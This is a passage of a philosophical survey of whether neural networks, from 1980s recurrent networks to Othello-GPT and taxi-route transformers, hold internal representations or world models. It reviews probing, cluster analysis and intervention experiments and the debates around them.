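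Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, raises another difficulty for the view that a chatbot's words refer to things but those of the model it is built on do not. A model might already answer so well that training on feedback changed none of its weights. The view would then imply that the model's words refer only after the training, even though the training did not change the model. Søgaard holds that structural similarity gives both chatbots and the models they are built on at least a weak form of reference, to a representation of the world if not to the world itself.

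Williams does not think the task alone settles the matter. A model whose task is only to predict text could still work out the real facts as a step towards the likely words. For example, to imitate someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the correct capital and then change it to a wrong one. To find out whether a model does this, Williams proposes adjusting its activations to match the real relations more closely, adjusting them separately to match the word statistics, and comparing the effects on performance. The test needs cases where the two differ, such as Australia, which text may link more often with Sydney than with Canberra.

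Chen and colleagues came close to running this test, but they varied only the match with real coordinates. They also scored answers on whether they were true, but on Williams's account the right standard for their models was how probable the answers were as text.

### Patterns of human language use

Durt, Froese and Fuchs (2023), in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, give an enactivist account of why models trained on text do so well. They argue that meaning belongs to the way people use words in travel, trade and conversation, and they reject the idea that language is pure form with its meaning somewhere outside it. Written text preserves part of the pattern of this use, so a network that models what they call its "statistical contours" also models some aspects of meaning, though in a limited and distorted way. They see no need to attribute understanding to the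 network, because the order in its output comes from the order in people's speech and writing.

Their paper does not discuss Gurnee and Tegmark's maps, but its argument extends easily to them. On this view, the map in Llama-2 would be a trace of how people who live among places write about them. Some of Barenholtz's findings fit this view well. The static vectors for names of eastern places lay closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and the vectors for western places to those for the names of American universities. Such words can help a probe estimate longitude, but they reflect who writes about a place and how.

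Durt and colleagues' account explains where the structure came from, but not what the network does with it. Even if human practices put the geography into the text, a network might still extract the layout and use it to answer questions about routes that nobody has described. In that case, the account would explain the structure's origin without showing that it isn't a map.

### Why board games avoid part of the problem

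The moves in an Othello transcript determine the state of the board, so the transcript cannot be out of date in the way that text about Poland can. Nobody describes the board to Othello-GPT, so the network cannot copy an existing description.

The board is also easier than a map to separate from the statistics of the sequences. When Li and colleagues edited the network's board into impossible positions, the predicted moves followed the altered board even though the transcript stayed the same. Moving a city on a language model's decoded map would be harder to interpret. Word statistics have a layout similar to the map's, so the edit would also change which words the city's vector was close to, and either change could explain the new answers.

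Researchers can make geography experiments more like board-game experiments by training networks on data that contains no human writing. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) trained transformers on seven geometric tasks generated from the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. It then added 100 invented cities in "Atlantis" and tested whether further training would fit them into the network's existing map. Some of the tasks interfered with fitting them in.

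Such a network cannot have copied its map from what people write about cities. But its training data would look the same if all 5,075 cities were fictional, so the data alone do not make it a map of the Earth. This is less of a problem for Othello-GPT, because any legal sequence of moves is enough to make a game of Othello.

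## Do the networks hold one coherent model or many local rules?

When experimenters changed one square or one piece inside an Othello or chess network, the predicted moves changed to fit. The network could have a single model of the game, or thousands of separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. Either could produce this result. The difference matters for the premise about correspondence because a jumble of rules might not correspond to the domain as a whole.

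### Same state, same future

A coherent model has to treat two sequences alike if and only if they lead to the same state. In Othello, different orders of moves can produce the same board with the same player to move. The same moves are then legal after either order.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, make this requirement precise for domains with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Let $q(s)$ be the state that a sequence $s$ leads to, and $L^W(q)$ the set of continuations that the rules allow from state $q$. Let $L^m(s)$ be the set that the network allows after $s$, meaning the continuations in which it gives every token more than some small probability. The network has recovered the domain if, for every legal sequence $s$,

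$L^m(s) = L^W(q(s))$.

Perfect prediction of the legal next tokens would guarantee a coherent model, but nearly perfect prediction does not. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and, say, 1,000 rows. Players drop discs into any column with room left until the board is full. A program that ignores the game and gives each column a probability of one seventh would still name a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because a column is rarely full. Two boards can differ by hundreds of discs and allow the same next moves, so only a long continuation distinguishes them.

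The two tests therefore use whole continuations. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and samples 30 continuations from the network after the first. The network passes only if it also allows all 30 after the second. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and finds the shortest continuations that are legal after the first but not after the second. Its recall score is the share of these differences that the network reproduces, and its precision score is the share of the distinctions the network makes that are real.

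### One rule in the Othello network

In 2024, a group of student researchers tried to work out how Othello-GPT gets from the moves to the board, and from the board to the next move. Their report, which Melanie Mitchell discusses in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), concluded that the network probably has no compact procedure for either step. It seems to combine many rules that each apply to a few squares and are often but not always right.

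One unit in the second layer, for example, becomes active when a player has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the board state towards "yours" for B4, C4 and D4. The four squares form a line in from the edge of the board, and D4 always has a disc because it is one of the four squares filled at the start. Suppose White has just played A4, with black discs on B4 and C4 and a white disc on D4. The move flips the two black discs, so the whole line is now white. Black moves next, so these discs are "yours" and the rule is right in this case.

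Suppose that B4, C4 and D4 are all black, E4 is empty, and White's move was legal only because it trapped a disc on a diagonal. Nothing on the line flips, so the three discs are still "mine", but the unit becomes active anyway. The students found that the network took longer to reach the right colours when this rule gave the wrong answer, and that later layers corrected the mistake. The network applies the rule only to this line, not to similar lines elsewhere on the board.

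The step from board to move looks much the same. The students counted 1,036 arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. For about three quarters of these arrangements, they found a single unit, in one of three later layers, that detected the arrangement almost perfectly. Other units responded to how many moves the players had made, whatever the moves were.

The network has too few layers to update the board move by move, so applying many rough rules at once and correcting the result may be close to the best it can do. The students also could not rule out that the network has a compact procedure alongside the rules.

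Whatever its methods, the network trained on random games passes both of Vafa and colleagues' tests. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 on the compression test, and 0.99 for precision and 1.00 for recall on the other. A patchwork of rules can evidently produce coherent behaviour. But the compression test started from boards reached in at least two of 1,000 random games, so most of them probably came from early in the game, when there is less to keep track of.

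The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, 0.65 for precision and 0.27 for recall. These scores are partly reasonable for a network that predicts people's choices, because the order in which two experts reached a position may be evidence about what they will do next. But this doesn't explain why the network so often failed to finish a legal game after Vafa and colleagues replaced some of its moves with random legal ones. With one move in ten replaced, only 5 per cent of its games stayed legal throughout, compared with 97 per cent for the network trained on random games.

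### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on routes between places where New York taxis had picked up and dropped off passengers. Each sequence gives an origin and a destination, then a list of directions such as north, north-west and east. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the input contains only routes through it. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third from random walks between the two points.

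All three networks did very well on the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and linear probes identified the taxi's current intersection 91 to 99 per cent of the time. The first network found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time for pairs of places that were not in its training data. All three scored much worse on the new tests. In the detour columns, Vafa and colleagues replaced the given share of the network's turns with random legal ones and counted the routes that were still valid.

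| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours (%) | 1% detours (%) | 10% detours (%) | 75% detours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest in traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

They then drew the map that the networks' routes implied, adding a new street only when a route could not follow a real one. Even the map from the network trained on random routes included streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they inserted errors at the same rate into correct routes, the map was much cleaner. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map of New York.

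The recall scores are somewhat unfair to the first two networks. A network trained on shortest routes should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, yet the test lowers its score for ruling that turn out. The detour results are better evidence, because after a detour the network only has to find some legal way to the destination. These two networks usually failed to do so once one turn in ten was random.

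### Boards with the same legal moves

Another way to test for coherence is to fine-tune a network, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board in a set of Othello openings. They fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled move sequences, checked how it labelled other sequences, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network generalizes based on the board, it should give sequences the same label when they lead to the same board, and often different labels when they lead to different boards.

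A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one. A transformer with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network scored only 0.46 at separating different boards that allow the same next moves, compared with 0.63 for boards that allow different moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the true one. They concluded that the networks often recover only enough of the board to work out which moves are legal.

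This fits the way the networks learn, since the loss on random games depends only on how well they predict legal moves. It is harder to reconcile with the probes that read over 99 per cent of squares correctly from Othello-GPT. However, a network that stored every square might also get a low score on this test, because it would tend to carry a label over from one board to similar ones, and boards that allow the same moves probably have more discs in common. The boards were similar in any case, because all the sequences came from 210 ten-move openings that end in the same board.

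The networks did better when the new task was related to the game. After fine-tuning to judge whether black or white had more discs, the transformer pretrained on Othello was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the one without pretraining. Learning to predict moves had given the network information about disc colours that helped with another task.

Planetary orbits gave a starker result. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did almost perfectly, and then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet. By Newton's law this force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

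$F \propto \dfrac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$

A search for the formula that best described the network's answers gave a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which leaves out distance. The network had evidently not learned Newtonian mechanics, but the task may not have required it. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a fixed ellipse, and a network could predict its position from the ellipse without representing force.

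### Moving the taxi

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied the taxi network trained on random routes. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections. The resulting vectors could be used to identify the taxi's location, and for 99.6 per cent of intersections they did so correctly on at least nine visits in ten.

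To find out whether the network uses this code, they chose pairs of intersections, X and T, that lie one turn away from the same destination but in different directions. If the destination is north of X and east of T, a taxi at X should turn north. With the taxi at X, they edited the activation $h$ at the eleventh of 48 layers:

$h \leftarrow h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$,

where $u_T$ and $u_X$ are the vectors for the two intersections. The input still placed the taxi at X, but in 93 per cent of 200 cases the network now chose the turn that was right for T. It did so in none of the cases without an edit, and in 8 per cent when the edit used a random intersection. As with the Othello edits, random damage could hardly produce this result.

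The network also seems to represent where the streets lead. Beckmann and colleagues added the vector for an intersection and then gave the network a turn as input. In 77 per cent of cases, the vector that grew most, out of 4,516, was the one for the correct next intersection.

They attribute the network's poor test results to how it stores this map. The vectors for the intersections occupy a small part of the available space, with 90 per cent of their variation in 244 of 1,600 dimensions. Because the vectors overlap, a signal for one intersection partly activates others. This does little harm while the signal for the current position is strong, but that signal weakens when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such positions make up about 0.1 per cent of those on ordinary training routes. On routes like those behind the reconstructed map, they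 made up 5.4 per cent, and 57 per cent of the illegal turns happened at them.

The compression test measured much the same weakness. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the position code gave the correct intersection for both routes. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The network therefore treated both routes as ending in the same place and made its mistakes later, on long and unusual continuations. As with the chess networks that an adversary provoked into illegal moves, it was impossible to tell from the failures alone whether the internal state was wrong or the network was using it badly.

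This explanation is well supported but incomplete. When Beckmann and colleagues added the correct position vector after every turn, the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, and the success rate under heavy detours rose only from 63 to 72 per cent.

They also found the grouping by legal moves that Vafa and colleagues had inferred from fine-tuning. For 91 per cent of intersections, the vector was closer to the average for intersections with the same legal turns than to the average for any other group. This network also has a map that separates individual intersections. The grouping makes some errors harmless, because a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one too.

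In the two networks trained on shortest routes, by contrast, the position code was reliable for only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections, and edits to it worked more than half the time for only 15 and 17 per cent. These figures may be too low, because Vafa and colleagues had used linear probes to read the current intersection from the same networks with over 90 per cent accuracy. But nobody has yet shown that these two networks use a map of individual intersections, and their performance collapsed under detours, which suggests that any such map is poor.

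### Rows, columns and boxes

A coherent internal state can also look patchy if the experimenter probes for the wrong units. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on worked solutions to Sudoku puzzles. In Sudoku, each row, column and three-by-three box of a nine-by-nine grid must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. The network completely solved 97.5 per cent of new puzzles.

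Linear probes for the digit in each cell never got above about 80 per cent accuracy. Anyone who stopped there might conclude that the network had only a partial model of the grid. But probes for whether a given digit was already present in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers, for all 243 combinations. This is the information that the rules of the puzzle call for. A digit can go in an empty cell only if it is absent from the cell's row, its column and its box:

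$\text{cand}(r,c) = \{1,\dots,9\} \setminus (\text{Row}_r \cup \text{Col}_c \cup \text{Box}_k)$

Kniazev and Fijalkow then took a digit that the network was about to place and edited the activations to indicate that the digit was already in that cell's row, column and box. The network's first choice changed in 99 per cent of cases. In the third and fourth layers, about three quarters of the new choices were valid on the original grid. This is weaker evidence than the Othello edits, which predicted the whole set of legal moves, but it suggests that the network uses the code. Kniazev and Fijalkow studied only one network and one kind of puzzle.

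The network uses this information through local mechanisms. Some attention heads deal mainly with one box or one group of columns, and lower the scores of digits already there. In the last layer, 91 units each respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left, and together they cover all 81 cells. These detectors are much like the separate Othello rules for each line of squares, and they too use information about the whole grid.

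### Bad maps and missing maps

Mitchell accepts that Othello-GPT's board state affects its moves, but she does not accept that it is a world model in the demanding sense of being abstract and easy to use. She compares the network's rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the positions of the planets. She points out that a network that works this way could not easily switch to a ten-by-ten board.

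The comparison with Ptolemy supports the view that the networks have a poor world model rather than none. His system was cumbersome and wrong about how the planets move, but it represented them in particular places at particular times. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* presents a scale for grading world models, proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, that runs from a table of memorized answers, through a map and a clockwork model of the solar system, to a simulator that could work out what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Each can answer questions that the one before it can't.

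Errors don't rule out representation either, since a state with content must be able to be wrong. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the objection that language models rely on shallow shortcuts and therefore don't represent the world.

Severe enough incoherence would count against representation itself. If two routes to an intersection left a network in unrelated states with unrelated effects, no state would correspond to that intersection, so the network could not represent it even incorrectly. Of the networks discussed here, the two trained on shortest taxi routes come closest to this. Under accounts of representation that require relations among internal states to match relations in the domain, less incoherence would be enough to rule out representation.

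Othello-GPT's rules are local, but they work through something very like a shared model. The rule about A4 changes what the board state indicates about B4, and the network's choice of moves depends on that state. This patchwork therefore differs from Rodney Brooks's robots, which anti-representationalists might cite as a parallel. Brooks built capable robots from layers of simple behaviours that did not share a map, and he thought robots could do without a central model.

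The networks trained on shortest routes fit Brooks's view better, because they navigate well in ordinary conditions with what may be a very poor map. They are also much more fragile than the network with the good map, as a defender of inner models would expect. But this comparison is confounded, because the network with the good map learned from about thirty times as many routes as one of the shortest-route networks and about three times as many as the other, and its routes wandered instead of taking the shortest path. Like Othello-GPT, the taxi networks also have no surroundings to sense, so they can't use Brooks's alternative to an inner model. The results matter less to Hutto and Myin, who could accept even a perfectly coherent map as structure without content.

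The taxi network's mistakes matter more for Chemero's claim that science can explain behaviour without mentioning representations. In 400 cases where the network was working normally, Beckmann and colleagues added the vector for the wrong intersection. At the highest strength, the network's preferred turn became illegal 48 per cent of the time, and each of those turns would have been legal at that intersection. The position code therefore helps explain the network's errors as well as its successes, and an explanation without it would need another way to predict which wrong turn the network takes.

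## What did studies of hidden units in the 1980s and 1990s settle?

More than thirty years before Othello-GPT, researchers trained small networks to predict letters and words, and found internal states that corresponded to structure missing from the input. Philosophers argued well into the 2000s about whether those states were representations. The results support the first premise of the argument from networks, about correspondence, and some bear on the second, about use. Van Gelder nevertheless published his case for the governor five years after the best known of these results.

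### Hidden units and cluster analysis

A network's hidden units lie between its input and output units. The experimenter decides what the input units stand for and what the output units should do, but the training algorithm determines what the hidden units do. The usual algorithm was back-propagation, which works backwards through the layers from the error at the output to calculate how a change in each weight would affect that error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, wrote that a network without hidden units has no internal representation and must rely on the coding of its input. In this usage, any hidden activity counts as representation, much as in machine learning today.

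To study hidden units, researchers often used cluster analysis. They ran the trained network on a set of inputs and recorded the hidden activations, each a list of $n$ numbers. The distance between two activations $a$ and $b$ is

$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i - b_i)^2}$.

A program joins the two closest activations into a group, then joins the next closest pair of activations or groups, and repeats this until a single tree contains them all. The experimenter then looks at what the inputs on each branch have in common.

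Cluster analysis uses no labels, so unlike a probe, it involves no trained classifier that might have learned the categories itself. But the tree it produces mainly reflects the largest differences among the activations, and the experimenter still has to decide what each branch corresponds to.

### Family trees and English spelling

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, made up two family trees of the same shape, one of twelve English people and one of twelve Italians. Together they contained 104 facts, such as who Colin's aunts are. A network received a person and a relationship and had to output the relative or relatives. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not indicate that any two people were alike. These units fed into a layer of only six units, where the network had to develop its own code for the 24 people.

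After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, Hinton read the code from the weights. One of the six units distinguished the English from the Italians. Another varied with generation, taking an intermediate value for the middle one, and a third indicated the branch of the family. None of the six encoded a person's sex. Hinton explained that the task didn't require it, because words like "aunt" and "nephew" already determine the sex of the answer. On the four remaining facts, the network got all four right in one training run and three right in the other, which is encouraging but a very small test.

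Hinton noticed that calling a unit a detector for "old" raises awkward questions about whether the network understands what "old" means. To avoid them, he suggested simply listing the people for whom the unit is active. An enactivist could accept that description. The training facts would have been the same if the families had been Norwegian and Greek, so nothing in those facts connects the first unit with Italy.

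Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained a network called NETtalk to convert spelling into speech sounds. It took in seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one, using 80 hidden units. They averaged the hidden activations for each of 79 letter-sound pairings and clustered the averages into a tree, which completely separated vowels from consonants. When they trained three networks from different random starting weights, the final weights looked nothing alike, but the three trees were nearly the same.

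Neither network learned by next-item prediction, in which the correct answer is the next item in the sequence. The experimenters supplied the correct answers, which were relatives for one network and sounds for the other.

### Predicting the next word

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, used a simple recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time. After each item, it copies its hidden activation into a set of context units, and these feed back into the hidden units along with the next item:

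$h_t = f(W x_t + U h_{t-1})$

Here $x_t$ is the current item, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden activation, $W$ and $U$ are tables of weights, and $f$ is a fixed function that keeps each value between 0 and 1. A simple recurrent network updates its state at each step and has access to earlier items only through that state, whereas Othello-GPT computes the board from the whole list of moves each time.

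In the best-known experiment, a program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words. Elman joined them into one stream of about 27,500 words with no breaks and trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word. Each word had its own input unit, so the input gave no clue to a word's meaning or part of speech. The network could rarely predict the exact word, but its outputs came close to the actual probabilities of the possible next words.

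Elman then averaged the hidden activations for each word over all its occurrences and clustered the 29 averages into a tree. The tree divided into verbs and nouns. The verbs divided by whether they took an object, and the nouns into animate and inanimate. The animate nouns divided into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small.

Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that averaging can produce such clusters without learning. Each hidden activation depends partly on the words before it, and words of the same class tend to follow the same words, so their average activations will be similar. Elman therefore also clustered the activations for every occurrence of each word, and none fell on a branch belonging to another word. This rules out some artefacts of averaging, but a comparison with an untrained network, like the one Li and colleagues made for Othello, would have tested more directly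 whether learning produced the clusters.

Plate's point also affects how we should interpret another of Elman's results. Elman replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", throughout a new set of sentences and ran the trained network on them without further training. The average activation for "zog" was in the same position as the earlier average for "man". The input unit for "zog" had never been active in training, so training had not changed its weights. The position of "zog" must have come from the context, through what the network had learned to predict after the preceding words.

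Elman wrote that hidden activations refer to other things, as symbols do. But he also wrote that the network did not know the content of its categories, because nothing in its input connected the words with the world. Jay McClelland compared the task to learning a language by listening to the radio. Today's dispute over whether language models contain maps of the world or only traces of word use is about the same missing connection between words and the world.

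In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), Elman moved on to sentences with relative clauses, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". To predict "feed" rather than "feeds", the network has to keep track of the plural "boys" while it processes "Mary chases". The network had 70 hidden units. It learned the task only when Elman trained it on simple sentences first and gradually added complex ones.

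Elman thought that cluster analysis showed the activations only indirectly and hid how one led to the next. He therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and plotted the network's path along those directions word by word. When two sentences differed only in whether the main subject was "boy" or "boys", their paths along the second component stayed apart through the relative clause and came together at the main verb, after which the difference no longer mattered. The paths for relative clauses resembled the path for a main clause but were shifted to another part of the space. This code became unreliable after about three levels of nested clauses.

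### A grammar with six states

The closest forerunner of the Othello work is an experiment in which the researchers knew the correct internal state exactly. In *Graded State Machines*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) generated strings of letters from a small grammar that psychologists had used to study human learning. The generator begins in state 0 and picks one of two letters at random, which determines its next state. It stops at state 5.

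| State | Possible letters and the state each leads to |
|---|---|
| 0 | T to 1, P to 2 |
| 1 | S to 1, X to 3 |
| 2 | T to 2, V to 4 |
| 3 | X to 2, S to 5 |
| 4 | P to 3, V to 5 |

Every letter appears twice, so the latest letter alone is not enough to predict the next one. After the sequence T, X, the generator is in state 3, and the next letter is X or S. After T, X, X, it is in state 2, and the next letter is T or V. The network receives only the letters, just as Othello-GPT receives only the moves.

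Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network with three hidden units on 60,000 strings generated by a grammar. The network then accepted all of 20,000 new grammatical strings and correctly classified 130,000 random strings, of which only 260 were grammatical. When the researchers clustered its hidden activations, the clusters matched the states of the grammar, regardless of the latest letter.

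They also reported that this neat match was the exception. A network with 15 hidden units learned the task with less training, but only states 4 and 5 had a single cluster each. The clusters for states 1, 2 and 3 split by the path the string had taken to reach the state, which makes no difference to what can come next. Even in the network with three hidden units, each cluster divided further by path, though with so few units the network had little room to store anything except the current state. A close match between clusters and grammar therefore depended on the network's size and was not necessary for perfect performance.

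The grammar also makes it hard to tell a code for states from a code for the next letter. Only states 1 and 3 allow the same next letters, X and S, so the two codes would differ only for that pair. Some networks with three hidden units gave these states almost identical activations and then could not distinguish the first X in a string from the second. Vafa and colleagues suspected that Othello networks similarly confused boards with the same legal moves. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues thought the hidden activations encoded the association between the input and the prediction, rather than either alone.

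### Does the observer choose the states?

Other researchers extracted whole state machines from recurrent networks. They divided the space of activations into regions, treated each region as a state and recorded which letters led from one region to another. Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that this method could produce machines that the networks did not implement.

By the standard definition, two situations are the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Nearby activations need not meet this condition. One of Kolen's examples is a rule that doubles a number and keeps only the part after the decimal point. Suppose the output is A when the number is below a third, C when it is above two thirds, and B otherwise. Starting from 0.300 or 0.301, the rule produces the same eight letters, ABABCBAB, but the ninth is C from 0.300 and A from 0.301. If both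 starting points were grouped into one region and treated as a single state, that state would behave in two different ways. Kolen showed that this could also happen in a small recurrent network, where a thousand starting points within 0.01 of one another began to give different outputs at the seventh step.

Kolen also objected that the kind of machine an observer finds depends on how the observer divides the states. In one example, an observer checks at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the right or the left, and writes down r or l. The record consists of runs of r followed by runs of l, whose lengths differ by at most one. Collected from wheels turning at many speeds, these records form a language that no machine with a fixed number of states can recognize, because it would have to count runs of any length. A context-free grammar, which is more powerful, can describe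 it. But if the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the three runs have to match, and a context-free grammar is no longer enough, even though the wheels are the same. Kolen concluded that "the researcher's bias" determines whether a continuous system counts as a finite-state machine.

This is a good argument against taking the output of a clustering program as a network's true set of states. It is weaker against the experiment with the six-state grammar. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues tested their network's behaviour on 150,000 strings and some very long ones, and the small differences within clusters never led to a wrong prediction. The wheel example also depends on pooling many wheels, since any one wheel, at a fixed speed, produces at most three different pairs of runs when the observer uses two regions. The definition Kolen relies on also gives a reason to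 prefer one division over another, because it groups activations together if they have the same consequences. By that test, the extra clusters in the 15-unit network are duplicates of the same states. Vafa and colleagues' compression test applies much the same idea to transformers.

### Beliefs, clusters and vehicles

The philosophical dispute was at first about beliefs. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that if certain networks are good models of human memory, people have no beliefs as common sense understands them. Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), called this the most widely debated argument of its kind.

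Ramsey and colleagues said that common sense treats beliefs as separate states that have meanings and cause behaviour. Suppose Alice believes that she can send her e-mail from the office and that she can find her research assistant there. She wants to do both, but it makes sense to say that only one of these beliefs made her go in today. Ramsey and colleagues described a network with four hidden units that judged 16 sentences, such as "dogs have fur", to be true or false. Every judgement depended on weights throughout the network, so no separate part stored the information about dogs and could act while the rest did nothing. When they trained another network on the same sentences plus one more, its weights were different throughout, and the two networks shared no obvious feature that could be the belief about dogs.

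Andy Clark, who later helped formulate the representation-hungry challenge, replied that Ramsey and colleagues were looking at the wrong level of description. The weights of the three NETtalk networks had nothing obvious in common either, but cluster analysis of their hidden-unit activations found the same grouping of vowels and consonants in all three. Ramsey and colleagues had anticipated this kind of reply. They argued that activations come and go, whereas a person goes on believing that dogs have fur while thinking about something else.

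Their argument did not deny that networks have representations, but Ramsey's *Do Connectionist Representations Earn Their Explanatory Keep?* (1997) came much closer to doing so. It concluded that the usual reasons for calling hidden units and weights representations were inadequate, and that researchers could stop using the word without losing any of their explanation of how these networks work. Ramsey later developed this criticism into a general demand, the job description challenge.

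Hinton's family-tree network got most of the facts it had not been trained on right because one unit sorted people by generation, and generation limits who can be whose aunt. One can trace how each input leads to each output without mentioning generations, but that would not explain the network's success on those facts. The explanation needs the match between the unit and the family tree. Ramsey could accept the match and still ask what calling it a representation adds.

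Another difficulty was explaining how two networks could represent the same thing. Paul Churchland had proposed that an activation gets its content from its position among the other activations a network can have. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that networks with different numbers of units have different spaces, so positions in one cannot be compared with positions in the other. In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell proposed comparing distances instead. They ran two networks on the same inputs, calculated the distance between every pair of activations within each network, and correlated the two lists of distances. The correlation was high for networks that had learned to name colours, even when they received the colours in different codes or had different numbers of hidden units.

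The method compares how activations are arranged, not what they are about. If one network learned only Hinton's English family and another only the Italian one, the distances between their activations could match perfectly even though they concerned different people. A similar arrangement also does not guarantee a similar mechanism, and Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues found that such comparisons can mislead researchers about how two systems work. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes a field that still has many competing measures of similarity and no agreement on what it means for two neural systems to be alike.

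Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, argued in favour of representation and attributed content to clusters of activations, rather than to single units or exact activations. A new input usually produces a new activation, but if that activation falls within a familiar cluster, the network processes it like the cluster's other members. This explains how the network can handle inputs it wasn't trained on. Several clusters could also share one content, as synonyms do, so the duplicates in the 15-unit network are no problem for Shea.

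Shea's idea fits Othello-GPT less easily. Most mid-game boards are new to the network, so whole boards are unlikely to form useful clusters. The idea would have to apply square by square, with clusters of activations for "mine", "yours" and "empty" along the directions that the probes found.

### What interventions added

Neither a cluster nor a successful probe shows that a network uses the structure it reveals. This problem is less serious for the early recurrent networks than for transformers. In a simple recurrent network, earlier letters can affect the prediction only through the context units. If the network makes different predictions after two occurrences of the letter X, some difference in the activation copied into those units must be responsible. In a transformer, attention gives each layer many routes to information about earlier tokens, so a board state that a probe can decode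 could have no effect on the prediction.

Interventions can show which differences between activations affect a network's predictions. The 15-unit grammar network had separate clusters for different routes to the same state. Replacing the contents of its context units with an activation from another route should leave the predictions unchanged, while an activation from a state that allows other letters should change them. Cluster analysis alone cannot establish either effect. Researchers ran a similar test on Othello-GPT by editing its representation of single squares, even on boards that no legal game could produce.

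The Othello edits also bear on the dispute about beliefs. They work on one square at a time, which shows that a network can spread its information over hundreds of units and still have separate, interpretable and causally effective states. Ramsey and colleagues could not find such states in theirs. But the Othello states concern the current position and last only as long as it does. The network's lasting knowledge of the rules is in its weights, the kind of storage Ramsey and colleagues had in mind. Stich later described their argument as one about models of belief or propositional memory.

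Whether such states have content is as open a question as it was in 1990. An edit to the grammar network might show that a certain activation makes it predict T or V. The activation could mean that the generator is in state 2 or that T or V comes next, or it could cause those predictions without meaning anything. Better edits might separate the first two possibilities, since the generator's state also determines what comes later, but they would not show that the activation has content that could be true or false.

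This is one reason why the early findings did not end anti-representationalism. Another is that anti-representationalists could claim some of them as their own. Elman's 1990 article cited van Gelder's work on representation in networks, so van Gelder already knew this research when he wrote about the governor. In the same article, Elman called the networks dynamical systems, and by 1991 he was explaining grammar in terms of paths through a space of activations. Kolen thought recurrent networks should be understood as dynamical systems and not as information processors. Elman also contributed a chapter on language to van Gelder and Port's 1995 collection of dynamical approaches to cognition.

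The networks were also poor evidence about brains. Hinton called back-propagation highly implausible as a model of learning in real neural networks, because it uses every connection in reverse and nothing like that was known to happen in the brain. He used the family trees to show what such a procedure could achieve, and left open how brains learn.

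## Do decoded board states do the job of a representation?

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey argues that anyone who calls an internal state a representation has to show that it works as one. This "job description challenge" bears directly on the third premise of the argument from networks, that a state is a representation with content if it corresponds to a domain and a system uses it.

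Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, illustrates the challenge with an imaginary physiologist who says that kidneys use representations to filter blood and, when asked how, describes the tubes and hormones that do the filtering. That description would explain how kidneys work but give no reason to call anything in them a representation.

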